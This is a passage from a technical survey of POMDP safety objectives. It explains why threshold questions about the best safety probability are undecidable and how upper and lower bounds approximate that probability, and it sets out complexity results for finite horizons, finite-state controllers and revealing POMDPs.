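The same argument works for other thresholds. If the run ends in the safe sink nine times as often as in the bad one, an agent that never stops is safe with probability 0.9. It can exceed 0.9 only by stopping after a word that the automaton accepts with probability above 0.9, and whether such a word exists is also undecidable.

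### Safety as reachability of a safe sink

The random ending works because it turns safety into a kind of reachability. *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol, 2011) calls an automaton absorbing if every letter leads from every state to an absorbing state with positive probability. Let η be the smallest of these probabilities. The probability that the run has not reached an absorbing state after n letters is at most (1 − η)ⁿ, so it eventually reaches one with probability one. Staying out of the bad states forever then has the same probability as reaching a safe absorbing state. In an ordinary POMDP the two probabilities can differ, since an agent may stay safe forever without reaching an absorbing state.

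The 2011 paper uses this in a second proof, a reduction from Post's correspondence problem. The process again encodes strings as fractions, but each letter also leads to the bad state with probability ½. An agent that never stops therefore fails with probability one. An agent that stops after a word w stays safe with probability 2^(−|w|) times the fraction that w encodes.

Because the run always ends, swapping the safe and bad sinks turns a safety probability p into 1 − p. The proof can therefore compare two fractions, as the older proof for finite words does. In the final process, an agent that never stops is safe with probability exactly ⅛, and only a word that solves Post's correspondence problem raises this probability above ⅛. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide whether some policy is safe with exactly a given probability.

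### The harder case of "at least"

In the process with the ⅓–⅓ sinks, there is always a policy that is safe with probability *at least* ½, because the agent can choose never to stop. This construction therefore doesn't show that the non-strict question is undecidable. Such a proof needs a process in which an endless sequence of actions reaches ½ only if it is the right sequence.

Chadha and colleagues achieve this by modifying Condon and Lipton's proof. Given a two-counter machine, they build a blind process in which the agent must write out the machine's run, again representing the counters as blocks of a's and b's. If the agent breaks the format, violates the machine's rules for changing control states or writes the halting state, the process moves to the bad sink. Each time the agent begins a new step, the process moves to each of the two sinks with probability ⅓.

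The process checks the counters with the four coins that Condon and Lipton use to compare two lengths, and it acts on each result immediately. It moves to the safe sink if the result is "same" and to the bad sink if it is "different". If there is no result, the run continues. Equal blocks are therefore equally likely to lead to either sink, while unequal blocks are more likely to lead to the bad one. The agent had to repeat the run in the original proof, but here it does not, because any advantage for the bad sink, however small, brings the total probability of staying safe below ½.

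The agent might still try to escape by never finishing a block. A comparison ordinarily gives its result at the end of the second block, so an agent that writes a's forever would never face one. The modified test can therefore act earlier:

- If the red coin has landed heads throughout the first block, and the blue and green coins have each landed tails, the result is bound to be "different". The process moves to the bad sink immediately.
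- If all four coins have landed tails, there will be no result. Every further letter in the block then ends the run with probability ⅔, with equal chances of the two sinks.

If the second block never ends, the orange, blue and green coins will each eventually land tails. Suppose the first block had length 2, so the red coin was flipped four times. With probability 1/16, it landed heads every time and the process goes to the bad sink. Otherwise, the two sinks are equally likely. The process therefore reaches the bad sink with probability 1/16 + 15/32 = 17/32, and the agent would have done better to finish the block.

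Every sequence of actions now ends the run with probability one. As long as the agent writes the genuine run, the two sinks are equally likely. After the first mistake, the bad sink is more likely, and no later actions can make up the difference.

If the machine runs forever, an agent that writes out the machine's run is safe with probability exactly ½. If the machine halts, the correct run leads to the halting state and every other sequence contains a mistake, so every policy is safe with probability below ½. Therefore, a policy that is safe with probability at least ½ exists exactly when the machine never halts.

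If the machine halts, the safety value can be only slightly below ½. For example, if it halts after 100 steps, an agent that writes the genuine run faces the halting state with probability at most 3⁻¹⁰⁰, so the safety value is below ½ by less than 10⁻⁴⁷.

### Which answers an algorithm can confirm

The two threshold questions differ in which answer an algorithm can confirm. For the strict question, whether some policy is safe with probability above λ, a yes answer always has a finite proof. For blind agents, Chadha and colleagues show that this proof is a finite sequence of actions followed by a cycle that the agent repeats forever.

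Suppose a blind policy is safe with probability above λ in a process with n states. At any time, call a state risky if the policy's next 2ⁿ actions can lead from it to a bad state. From a risky state, the process fails during those actions with at least some fixed positive probability. The probability of being in a risky state without having failed must therefore shrink to zero, since otherwise the failure probabilities would add up to more than one. So at some time the states that are neither bad nor risky have a total probability above λ. From those states, the next 2ⁿ actions are certain to be safe. There are fewer than 2ⁿ possible supports, so one of them occurs twice during these actions, and the agent can stay safe forever by repeating the actions between the two occurrences.

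An algorithm can thus try every combination of a finite sequence and a cycle until it finds one that beats λ. For POMDPs in general, it can try the finite-state controllers of Chakraborty and colleagues instead. No algorithm can also confirm every "no" answer, because running the two algorithms side by side would decide an undecidable question.

For the non-strict question, whether some policy is safe with probability at least λ, an algorithm can confirm the answer no. It computes the best probability of staying safe for one step, then two, then three, and so on. These numbers converge to the safety value from above, so they eventually fall below λ if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, they never do, and the algorithm runs forever. The user cannot tell from the numbers computed so far whether a later one will fall below λ.

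Searching for a good policy does not decide the non-strict question either, since the only policy that meets the threshold may need infinite memory. Chadha and colleagues give an example built from the three-state automaton that reads binary fractions. With *reject* as the bad state, an agent that plays the binary digits of a number x stays safe with probability x. By running several copies side by side, they obtain a process that is safe with probability x⁴(1 − x²)², which reaches its maximum of 1/16 at x = 1/√2. The binary digits of 1/√2 never settle into a repeating pattern, so no finite-state controller can play them, and a search through such controllers would never find the policy that meets the threshold of 1/16.

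In the strict case, by contrast, restricting the agent to finite-state controllers never changes the answer, so the restricted question is equally undecidable.

A designer might also ask whether *every* policy is safe enough, in which case the agent needs no filter. This question concerns the highest probability of reaching a bad state, so the simple reduction with a "stop" action works without a random ending. A policy that never stops causes no problem for this reduction, because one safe policy does not make every policy safe. Together, these results give the following for any λ strictly between 0 and 1.

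| Question | Answer that an algorithm can confirm |
|---|---|
| Is some policy safe with probability above λ? | yes |
| Is some policy safe with probability at least λ? | no |
| Is every policy safe with probability at least λ? | no |
| Is every policy safe with probability above λ? | neither |

One finite sequence of actions that fails with probability above 1 − λ is enough to refute the claim in the third row. A counterexample to the claim in the last row may be a policy whose probability of failure approaches 1 − λ but doesn't reach it in any finite number of steps. Chadha and colleagues show that deciding the last row's claim is much harder than the halting problem. Even a program with access to a solver for the halting problem couldn't do it.

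Such a solver would be enough for the first three questions, since a program could use it to check whether the confirming search ever stops. It would not be enough for positive Büchi, even when the agent is blind. *Power of Randomization in Automata on Infinite Strings* (Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, 2011) proves that this question is as hard as deciding whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs. Safety thresholds are therefore among the easier undecidable problems.

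### Artificial processes, blind agents and exact ties

The undecidability proofs use artificial POMDPs based on runs of counter machines. The POMDPs engineers meet in practice may still be easy to analyse, and some restricted classes do have algorithms. But the developer of a general-purpose program must either restrict its inputs or accept that it will sometimes give no answer.

The features that make the proof work are also less contrived than its probabilities of ⅓ make them look, because those values are convenient but unnecessary. If each letter ended the run with probability only 0.2%, split evenly between the two sinks, an agent that never stopped would still be safe with probability ½. Stopping after a two-letter word with ρ = 0.6 would then give ½ + 0.998² · 0.1, about 0.5996. Models commonly assume a small constant chance that the mission ends, well or badly. Chadha and colleagues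 introduced monitors both as randomised algorithms that watch a running system and as models of systems that can fail. A monitor that watches a system is too cautious to be useful if it permits no stream, so its designer has a practical reason to ask whether it permits any, which is the undecidable question.

Both reductions use agents that observe nothing, while real agents have sensors. If the agent observes the whole state, every threshold question can be decided by linear programming. But if its observations carry no information about the automaton's state, the problem remains undecidable, even if the agent also observes when the run has ended and in which sink. Until then, it learns only that the run is still going, so its policy is still a fixed sequence of actions, and once the run has ended, it can no longer change the outcome.

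Some control problems are inherently blind. *Distribution-based objectives for Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Genest and Vyas, 2018) describes a population of yeast cells under stress, each with a high, medium or low concentration of a certain protein. The experimenter can put the cells on a saline or a sorbitol substrate. On the saline substrate, for instance, 20% of the cells with a low concentration change to a high concentration in one time step. If the whole population shares one substrate, the experimenter acts as a blind agent, like the examiner who has to give all candidates the same problems.

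Akshay and colleagues study a different kind of safety, in which the proportions must stay within given limits, such as between a quarter and a half of the cells having a high concentration. They ask whether some starting mixture within the limits lets the experimenter keep the population there forever. If each cell can have its own substrate, this can be decided in polynomial time. If all cells must get the same one, the question is undecidable when the limits may include strict inequalities.

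In the first reduction, the safety value is ½ if no word works, and it may be only slightly above ½ if one does. This is true even for Condon and Lipton's automata, which have a wide gap between acceptance probabilities, because the random ending shrinks that gap by a factor of three for every letter. For a counter machine that halts after ten steps, the word needs roughly 10⁶¹ copies of the run, so in decimal the safety value would be 0.5 followed by more than 10⁶⁰ zeros before the next nonzero digit.

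Distinguishing such a number from ½ has no practical use, because the transition probabilities in a model usually have errors far larger than the difference. Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that simplifications in the model can make it hard to choose the right λ. The reductions do not rule out approximation either. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) proves that an algorithm can compute the safety value of any POMDP to any desired precision, which is impossible for reachability.

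But ties can arise from the way the threshold is chosen. In the first reduction, λ is the safety probability of an agent that never stops, so the undecidable question is whether any policy is safer than waiting. Comparing a proposed system with a default course of action sets the threshold in the same way, and whenever the default is already the safest policy, the highest achievable safety probability equals the threshold. An approximation can show that no policy is safer than the default by more than, say, one in a million, but no algorithm can always establish that no policy is safer at all.

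## How closely the best safety probability can be computed

An algorithm can compute the safety value of any POMDP to any precision, even though no algorithm can always tell whether the value exceeds a given λ. *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Giro, 2010) proved this for agents that observe nothing, and Bertrand and colleagues extended it to all POMDPs.

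The algorithm computes an upper and a lower bound on the value. The upper bound is Uₙ, the best probability of staying safe for n steps. Uₙ falls towards the value as n grows, but you can't tell from Uₙ alone how close it is, so the algorithm also needs a lower bound that rises to the value.

### A lower bound from a bet

After n steps, the agent's belief support may be outside the winning region even though a proper subset of it is winning. In the fog example, this happens one step after E, when the support is {A2, D}. The agent can bet that it is in A2, which is true with probability ½, and follow a policy that is safe from there.

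In general, the agent bets that the true state is in the winning subset of its support with the highest total belief. It then plays actions that are safe for that subset and updates the subset after each observation as it would update a support. If it gets an observation that the subset could not have produced, the bet was wrong and the agent can play any action.

Let Lₙ be the highest probability of a correct bet after n steps, over all plans for those steps. Some policy stays safe with at least this probability, so Lₙ never exceeds the safety value. Lₙ also never decreases as n grows, because an agent that could bet after n steps can instead play one more safe action, which moves the whole probability of its subset into winning subsets.

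From E, the bet just described gives L₁ = ½, and U₂ = ½ because the second action is fatal in one of the two states. The bounds therefore meet at the safety value after two steps. The table shows both bounds for two other examples, the hidden chain and the tiger problem in which the agent may listen three times and must then open a door.

| Steps | Hidden chain, lower | Hidden chain, upper | Tiger, lower | Tiger, upper |
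|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.939 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.939 | 0.939 |

In the tiger problem, the lower bound rises as the agent hears more sounds, since it can guess that the tiger is on the side where most of the sounds came from. The upper bound stays at 1 until the agent has to open a door.

In the hidden chain, the lower bound reaches the value after one step, when the agent bets that it is in the absorbing safe state. The upper bound is ½ + 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches ½ as n grows but never reaches it.

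### Why the bounds always converge

Chadha and colleagues prove that, for blind agents, the probability of being in a state from which the policy can still fail soon must shrink to zero. The same argument works for agents with observations, and counting the failures also shows how fast the two bounds approach each other.

Let k = 2^|S|, where |S| is the number of states, and let η be the smallest positive transition probability. Take the best plan for J · k steps and divide the steps into J windows of k steps. Given the agent's history at the start of a window, a non-bad state is risky if the plan can lead from it to a bad state before the window ends, and secure otherwise.

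The secure states that are possible after a given history form a winning support. From any of them, the plan is certain to stay safe for the next k steps, and because k is larger than the number of supports, this is enough to guarantee safety forever. The agent can therefore act as if the true state is secure, which is correct unless the process has already failed or is in a risky state.

The risky states cannot keep much probability for long. From each of them, some path of at most k steps leads to a bad state, and the process follows it with probability at least η^k. If the process is in a risky state with probability rⱼ at the start of window j, then it fails during that window with probability at least rⱼ · η^k. A run fails only once, so these probabilities add up to at most 1:

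(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_J) · η^k ≤ 1.

The smallest of the J numbers is therefore at most 1/(J · η^k). At the start of that window, the process has avoided failure with probability at least U_Jk, since the plan achieves this even over the whole J · k steps. Subtracting the risky part leaves at least U_Jk − 1/(J · η^k) for the secure states. The lower bound is at least this large, so

U_Jk − L_Jk ≤ 1/(J · η^k).

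Taking J = 1/(ε · η^k), rounded up, is enough to bring the two bounds within ε of each other, and gives a horizon of about k/(ε · η^k) steps.

An algorithm can compute Uₙ and Lₙ for n = 1, 2, 3, … until they differ by at most ε, which the horizon bound guarantees will happen. It then returns a policy and an interval that contains the safety value, and the policy achieves the lower end of the interval.

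Bertrand and colleagues reach the result by a more general route. They treat the POMDP as a fully observed process whose states are beliefs, and they use a property called decisiveness. A random process without choices is decisive if, with probability one, it reaches either the target or a state from which the target can't be reached. Simple upper and lower bounds converge for such processes, including infinite ones. However, the belief process of a POMDP may not be decisive. In the hidden chain, the agent survives with probability ½ but never reaches a belief that rules out failure. Bertrand and colleagues give a similar example, so they have to allow for a modified belief process. The bet serves this purpose here because it doesn't require the agent ever to become certain.

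Giro's method for blind agents also uses two bounds. One comes from trying every sequence of r actions, and the other from trying every endless sequence made of at most r actions followed by a loop of at most 2^|S| actions. Giro studied systems whose environment chooses their inputs without seeing their state. For example, a designer may want to know whether a system sends a message with probability at least 0.8 whatever resources become available. The environment is then the blind agent, and the "bad state" it might avoid is the one in which the message has been sent. Giro's algorithm returns the pessimistic end of the interval between the two bounds, which gives the designer a guarantee.

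### How long the computation can take

The horizon bound is very large even for small models. With five states, k is 32. If η = ½ and ε = 0.01, then η^k is about 1 in 4.3 billion, and the bound is about 1.4 · 10¹³ steps.

A better estimate of the number of steps needed replaces k with the number of rounds in which the support algorithm deletes something. A plan that is certain to stay safe for that many steps starts from a winning support, so the windows can be that short. In the hidden chain, k is 16 and the original bound for ε = 0.01 is about 100 million steps. The support algorithm deletes supports in only two rounds, so the better bound is 2 · 4 · 100 = 800 steps. The upper and lower bounds on the safety probability are within 0.01 of each other after seven steps.

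Each additional step also adds a lot of computation. The simplest way to compute Uₙ is to go through all histories of length n, and with two actions and two observations there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, histories of length 30. An algorithm can save work by merging histories that lead to the same belief. In the worst case, the horizon grows doubly exponentially with the number of states, and the number of histories is exponential in the horizon, so the total time is at most triply exponential. Giro described the algorithm for blind agents as nonprimitive recursive, meaning that its running time might grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, and gave no explicit bound. The horizon bound applies to that algorithm, so it also takes at most triply exponential time.

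Some models need huge horizons. One is the example with four loops of 2, 3, 5 and 7 states, in which the agent had to count to 210 before playing the action #, with that action removed. The model has 19 states. The agent can still be certain of staying safe until the count reaches 210, but then each remaining action is fatal in one of the four loops. Each trip from the start state reaches that count with probability 2⁻²⁰⁹ and then fails with probability ¼, so over endless trips the agent fails with probability one and the safety value is 0. The lower bound is always 0 because no state is winning, even for an agent that knows it starts there. Yet the probability of staying safe for 10⁶¹ steps is still about 99.9%.

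The test for positive safety would settle this case by showing directly that the value is 0. But suppose the first move leads with probability ½ to a state that is safe forever. The value is then ½, the test shows only that it is positive, and the upper bound still stays close to 1 for more than 10⁶¹ steps. No method that uses only these two bounds can find the value sooner.

If a robot will take at most a million steps, an engineer may need the best probability of staying safe for that many steps rather than the safety value. In the example, this probability is close to 1, although the value over an infinite run is ½.

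### Discounting failures that come late

Chakraborty and colleagues approximate safety using discounted rewards, because their planners are designed for them. The agent gets a reward of −1 when it enters a bad state and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the penalty for failing after T steps is γ^T. The policy's score is 1 minus the average penalty over all runs, where a run that never fails has a penalty of 0. As γ approaches 1, the score of any fixed policy approaches its probability of staying safe.

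The score is never below this probability, but it may be well above it. In the hidden chain, the score for γ = 0.95 is about 0.57, while the true value is 0.5. A policy that is certain to fail after exactly 100 steps scores 0.994, because 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. For any fixed γ below 1, a policy that is certain to fail can still score close to 1 if it fails late enough. A high score alone therefore does not show that a policy is safe, and how close γ must be to 1 depends on the policy. Chakraborty and colleagues use a model checker, a program that computes each controller's exact probability of staying safe, so a misleading score cannot make their method accept an unsafe controller.

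A single γ does work for the best score, though not for the score of every policy. A policy that fails within n steps receives a penalty of at least γⁿ, so no policy can score more than Uₙ + (1 − γⁿ). If n is large enough that Uₙ is close to the safety value, and γ is close enough to 1 that γⁿ is also close to 1, then the best score is close to the safety value. The horizon bound gives a suitable n and therefore a suitable γ. With the five-state figures, γ would have to be within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1.

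### Finite-state controllers are enough

The policy behind the lower bound is a finite-state controller. It needs finitely many memory states to follow a fixed plan for n steps, and after that it only has to remember the subset it has bet on. So for every ε > 0, some finite-state controller has a safety probability within ε of the safety value. If the value exceeds λ, we can choose ε smaller than the difference, and that controller's safety probability also exceeds λ. This proves the theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues that finite-state controllers suffice for strict thresholds.

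Their own proof has a gap. They let W be the set of beliefs from which the agent can stay safe with probability one. Their Lemma 2 states that, under any policy, the agent has probability zero of staying safe forever without its belief entering W. If this were true, a controller could follow the original policy until the belief entered W and then switch to a policy that is safe with probability one.

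The hidden chain is a counterexample to the lemma. A belief belongs to W only if it gives probability one to state 2, the absorbing safe state. As long as the agent survives, its belief also gives some probability to state 1, so the belief never enters W. The agent nevertheless survives forever with probability ½, which would be zero if the lemma were true.

According to the proof of the lemma, the process fails within |S| steps with probability at least η^|S| from every belief outside W. In the hidden chain, this bound would be (½)⁴ = 1/16. But the probability of failing from a risky state must be multiplied by the probability that the process is in that state. After five steps without a failure, the belief in state 1 is 1/17, so the probability of failing within the next four steps is 15/16 · 1/17, or about 0.055. This is below 1/16, and it keeps falling as more steps pass without a failure.

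Windows of |S| steps are also too short. The modified loop example has 19 states, but the agent can be certain of staying safe for 210 steps before it faces any risk. The proof of the positive-safety test in the 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues has the same error, since it also uses only |S| steps. Both theorems remain true. Windows of 2^|S| steps repair the 2009 proof. The proof of the theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues needs both these longer windows and the bet, which lets the controller switch while the agent is still uncertain.

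The theorem does not bound the size of the controller. For a given precision ε, the horizon bound limits the size, but the limit is extremely large. For a given threshold λ, no algorithm can compute such a limit from the model. If one could, it would decide the strict threshold problem, which is undecidable, by checking the finitely many controllers up to that size. Therefore, for any computable estimate of the size, there are models in which some controllers beat the threshold, but all of them are larger than the estimate.

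### Why the threshold question stays undecidable

The two bounds settle the threshold question whenever the safety value differs from λ. The lower bound eventually rises above λ if the value is above λ, and the upper bound eventually falls below λ if the value is below it. The algorithm may run forever only when the value equals λ, in which case λ always stays between the two bounds. In the hidden chain with λ = ½, for example, we can't tell after any finite number of steps whether the upper bound will converge to ½ or to a value just above it.

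For a model as simple as the hidden chain, we can work out the limit by hand. In general, no algorithm can rule out that the value is slightly above λ, because the difference can be smaller than any positive bound computed from the model in advance. Suppose an algorithm could compute from each model a number g > 0 such that the value is never above λ by less than g. It could then approximate the value with an error of at most g/3 and check whether the result is at least λ + 2g/3 or at most λ + g/3. This would decide the strict threshold problem, which is undecidable, so no algorithm can compute such a g.

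There are computable gaps just below 1 and just above 0 in which the best safety probability never falls. These gaps follow from the arguments about probability-one and positive safety. An algorithm could therefore decide whether the probability is 1, and whether it is positive, by approximating it closely enough, though the support algorithm is much faster.

Giro left open whether an algorithm can compute the value exactly for blind agents. If "exactly" means in a form that can be compared with a given fraction, the threshold results of Chadha and colleagues imply that no algorithm can, because such an algorithm would decide the threshold problem, which is undecidable.

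If the user accepts a small tolerance, however, an algorithm can always halt with a correct answer. Suppose the required safety probability is 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.001. The algorithm runs until the two bounds are within 0.001 of each other. If the lower bound is at least 0.899, the algorithm returns a controller that is safe with probability at least 0.899. Otherwise the upper bound is below 0.9, so no policy meets the requirement. When the value lies between 0.899 and 0.9, the algorithm may return either answer, and both are true.

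Programs that explore only part of the belief process can also use the lower bound, since they need to assign a value to the beliefs where they stop. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the model checker Storm often has difficulty with safety objectives because it does not guarantee a safe policy from those beliefs. Betting on a winning subset would supply such a policy whenever the support contains a winning state.

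### Why the method fails for reachability

For reachability, evaluating longer and longer plans gives lower bounds that converge to the value, but upper bounds that converge to it are missing.

The natural candidate for an upper bound is the probability that the agent can still reach the goal. In a version of the tiger problem where each sound comes from the correct side with probability only ½, listening gives no information, so the agent can only guess and opens the safe door with probability ½. But however long it listens, it can still open the safe door, so the candidate bound stays at 1 although the value is ½.

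In the safety proof, the probability of being in a risky state falls toward zero because a risky state is by definition one from which the policy's next actions can cause a failure. If the policy removes the risk, the state is no longer risky and the agent can bet on it. By contrast, an agent trying to reach a goal can postpone its decision without risking failure, so it may remain undecided with high probability forever. Whether waiting longer will eventually help can depend on an arbitrarily long computation, as in the proof with two-counter machines.

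Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that the model checkers PRISM and Storm compute correct lower and upper bounds on reachability probabilities, but that these bounds are not, in general, guaranteed to converge to the value.

Older papers often leave this difference unclear. In 2009, Chatterjee and colleagues wrote that the quantitative analysis of POMDPs is undecidable "even for computing approximations of the maximal probabilities", citing the undecidability results from planning. This claim is correct for reachability but not for safety. The 2013 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues lists safety and reachability together among the objectives whose quantitative problem is undecidable. This is true of exact thresholds, but a reader could easily conclude that neither value can be approximated.

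An algorithm can approximate the lowest probability of entering a bad state in a POMDP, so a designer can estimate how safe the best policy is. No algorithm can approximate the highest probability for all POMDPs, because this is an ordinary reachability value with the bad states as the goal. A designer therefore has no general method for estimating how dangerous the worst policy is when nothing restricts the agent's choices.

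## Restricted problems and models that algorithms can solve

The undecidability proofs need an agent that can write out a computation of any length and a process that checks it with coin flips the agent cannot see. An algorithm can decide or approximate more if we limit the number of steps, the agent's memory or how much of the process is hidden from the agent. Each limit excludes cases that a designer may care about.

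### A fixed number of steps

If an agent takes at most n steps, there are only finitely many plans, so the threshold problem is decidable. Backward induction on the tree of histories finds the best plan. For each history, the algorithm gives every state a weight, which is the probability that the agent's actions produce the history's observations and leave the process in that state. After n steps, the value of a history is the total weight of the states that are not bad. For a shorter history, the algorithm adds up the values of the histories that each action may lead to next and keeps the largest sum. The value at the root is Uₙ, the best probability of staying safe for n steps.

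In the fog example, an agent that starts in E has weight ½ on each of A2 and D after one step. Either action then moves one of these weights to X, so U₂ = ½.

The tree grows exponentially with n, but the algorithm can explore it one branch at a time, storing only the current history and the partial sums along it. If n is at most polynomial in the size of the model, polynomial memory is enough, so the problem is in PSPACE.

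*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, by reduction from a game on logical formulas. Two players take turns setting the variables of a formula made of clauses, and the first player wins if every clause is true. Deciding whether the first player can always win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the POMDP, the agent sets the first player's variables, and the process sets the others at random, in view of the agent. The process secretly picks one clause at the start and moves to a bad state at the end if that clause is false. If the first player can always win, the agent can stay safe with probability one. Otherwise, every policy has some chance of leaving the secret clause false. The state records only the clause, the current turn and whether the clause is true yet, so 200 clauses and 50 variables require about 20,000 states.

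If the agent sets all the variables, it has nothing to observe, and the question is whether any assignment makes the formula true. This matches the paper's result that the problem without observations is NP-complete. The paper also gives evidence that no program is likely to be able to act optimally with polynomial time and memory while the process runs, even after unlimited precomputation.

The problem becomes somewhat easier if the agent may use only policies with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that finding the best such policy for a fixed number of steps is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. PP contains problems such as deciding whether a random computation succeeds more than half the time. An algorithm can guess a short policy, but evaluating it is PP-complete because its actions may depend on the whole history.

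A finite horizon gives no guarantee after step n. In the example with loops of prime length and no # action, the agent can be certain of surviving 210 steps, but its safety value over an infinite run is 0.

### Limited memory

A finite-state controller is much easier to evaluate. Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain, so the pair of process state and memory state forms a Markov chain. Solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per pair gives the probability of ever entering a bad state. With 1,000 process states and 50 memory states, the system has 50,000 unknowns.

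Finding a good controller is the hard part. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for deterministic controllers with a fixed amount of memory. An algorithm can guess a controller and check it by solving the equations. It only needs to consider controllers without memory, because one can build the memory into the model. Each state then includes the controller's memory state, which the agent observes, and each action also chooses the next memory state.

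Randomised controllers can do better than deterministic ones of the same size. Suppose a blind process has states 1, 2 and 3, plus an absorbing safe state and an absorbing bad state.

- From state 1, action a leads to state 2 and b leads to the bad state.
- From state 2, a leads to state 3 and b leads to the safe state.
- From state 3, a leads to the bad state and b leads to the safe state.

An agent with two memory states can play a and then b, which is always safe. A deterministic memoryless agent plays the same action forever and always fails. A memoryless agent that plays a with probability p at every step is safe with probability p(1 − p²), because it must play a in state 1 and then avoid playing a twice in a row. The best choice is p = 1/√3, which gives a safety probability of about 0.385.

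The best p is irrational, although every transition in the model is deterministic. An algorithm therefore can't guess the best randomised controller and write its probabilities exactly as fractions, so the argument that puts the problem for deterministic controllers in NP does not carry over. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) shows that the problem for randomised controllers is NP-hard, at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, and in PSPACE.

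Their proofs use the simplest randomised controller, which draws every action from the same distribution and observes nothing. The objective is discounted cost, which is equivalent to a safety objective. If the run ends at each step with a fixed probability, and the chance of ending in the bad state is proportional to the cost of that step, then the total probability of ending in the bad state is proportional to the discounted cost.

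The NP-hardness proof, like the one about combining antichains, reduces from the independent-set problem. The process has one state and one action for each vertex of the graph, and each action moves the process to the state for its vertex. The agent incurs a cost whenever two successive choices are the same vertex or adjacent vertices. Its best strategy is to choose uniformly at random from a largest independent set. If that set has k vertices, two successive choices are the same with probability 1/k and never adjacent, so the lowest cost determines k.

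For the second result, the process starts in one of several states, each with its own cost and exit action, and stays there until the agent happens to play that action. The agent should play the exit actions of higher-cost states more often. With costs of 1 and 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best probabilities for the two exit actions are about 30% and 70%. In general, the lowest total cost is proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of the costs. Comparing it with a target therefore amounts to asking whether √c₁ + … + √cₙ is at most some whole number d, which is the square-root-sum problem. Nobody knows how many digits of the roots an algorithm may need, and Vlassis and colleagues note that the problem has not even been proved to be in NP.

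Later work found the exact complexity of one version of the problem. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) shows that searching for a randomised controller is equivalent to choosing the unknown probabilities in a parametric Markov chain, a chain whose transition probabilities contain variables. States with the same observation share the same variables. In the example above, the shared variable is p. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* proves that such chains can encode arbitrary polynomials, after shifting and scaling. For example, adding 2 to the polynomial y − 2x²y and dividing by 8 gives

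(2(1 − x)xy + 2(1 − x)y + 2(1 − y) + y) / 8.

All the coefficients are now positive and add up to 7/8, so a chain can pick one of the four terms with probabilities 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, or go to a dead end with the remaining probability 1/8. If it picks a term, it tosses the coins that make up that term. Deciding whether some memoryless controller is safe with probability *at least* λ is therefore as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This makes the problem complete for the existential theory of the reals, a complexity class between NP and PSPACE.

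*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) gives this result for POMDP policies without distinguishing strict from non-strict thresholds. For "above λ", the 2020 paper proves only NP-hardness and leaves the exact complexity open. It also cites a result that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of variables is fixed, so a model may have many states as long as the controller has few probabilities to choose.

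A memory limit also rules out the computations that the undecidability proofs need. A blind deterministic controller with m memory states starts repeating its actions after at most m steps, so it cannot write out a long, non-repeating run. Even if no controller of the chosen size meets the threshold, a larger one might, and no algorithm can compute from the model how large it would have to be.

### Processes that sometimes reveal their state

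Other restrictions limit the model but not the agent's policy. A POMDP is revealing if, whenever an action can move the process to a state s′, there is a positive probability that the process moves there and the agent receives an observation that only s′ can produce. This definition needs observations that can vary between visits to the same state. Asadi and colleagues (2025) point out that a revealing POMDP with one fixed observation per state would be an MDP. The version of the tiger problem in which listening gives an unmistakable sign 5% of the time is revealing if the agent also sees what is behind the door it opens. The original version is not revealing, however accurate the listening is.

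No algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal in every POMDP. For revealing POMDPs, Asadi and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm that approximates the highest probability of satisfying any parity objective, including safety. An algorithm can already approximate the safety value of any POMDP, but the general bound on its running time is triply exponential. In revealing POMDPs, limit-sure and almost-sure success also coincide for all parity objectives, and deciding whether such success is possible is EXPTIME-complete.

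The counter-machine construction fails because a revelation tells the agent the state, which makes the hidden results of earlier coin tosses irrelevant. If the probability of a revelation is 5% per step, the process gets through 1,000 steps without one with probability about 5 · 10⁻²³, but checking a genuine ten-step run takes around 10⁶¹ copies of it. A process could still check short pieces of a computation between revelations, but long stretches without a revelation affect the value so little that an approximation can ignore them.

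The algorithm also has to deal with agents that postpone their decision forever. Asadi and colleagues call an action reliable if playing it doesn't lower the best achievable probability of success. They prove that an agent that picks reliable actions at random will eventually learn that it is in a goal state or in a state from which no goal is reachable. They also bound the time this takes, so the algorithm needs to plan only for a limited number of steps and can use a finite set of sample beliefs.

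In *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) extend the method to long-run averages, where the agent tries to maximize its average reward per step over an infinite run. No algorithm can approximate the best achievable average for POMDPs in general, but for revealing POMDPs the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

Their algorithm looks for groups of supports that the agent can stay within forever and move between. The best long-run average within such a group doesn't depend on where the agent starts, because the agent can wait for a revelation and then move to wherever it needs to be, and the delay doesn't affect the average. The algorithm then turns the problem into a reachability problem, in which the agent may commit to any state the process reveals and then reaches the goal with probability equal to the best average available from that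 state.

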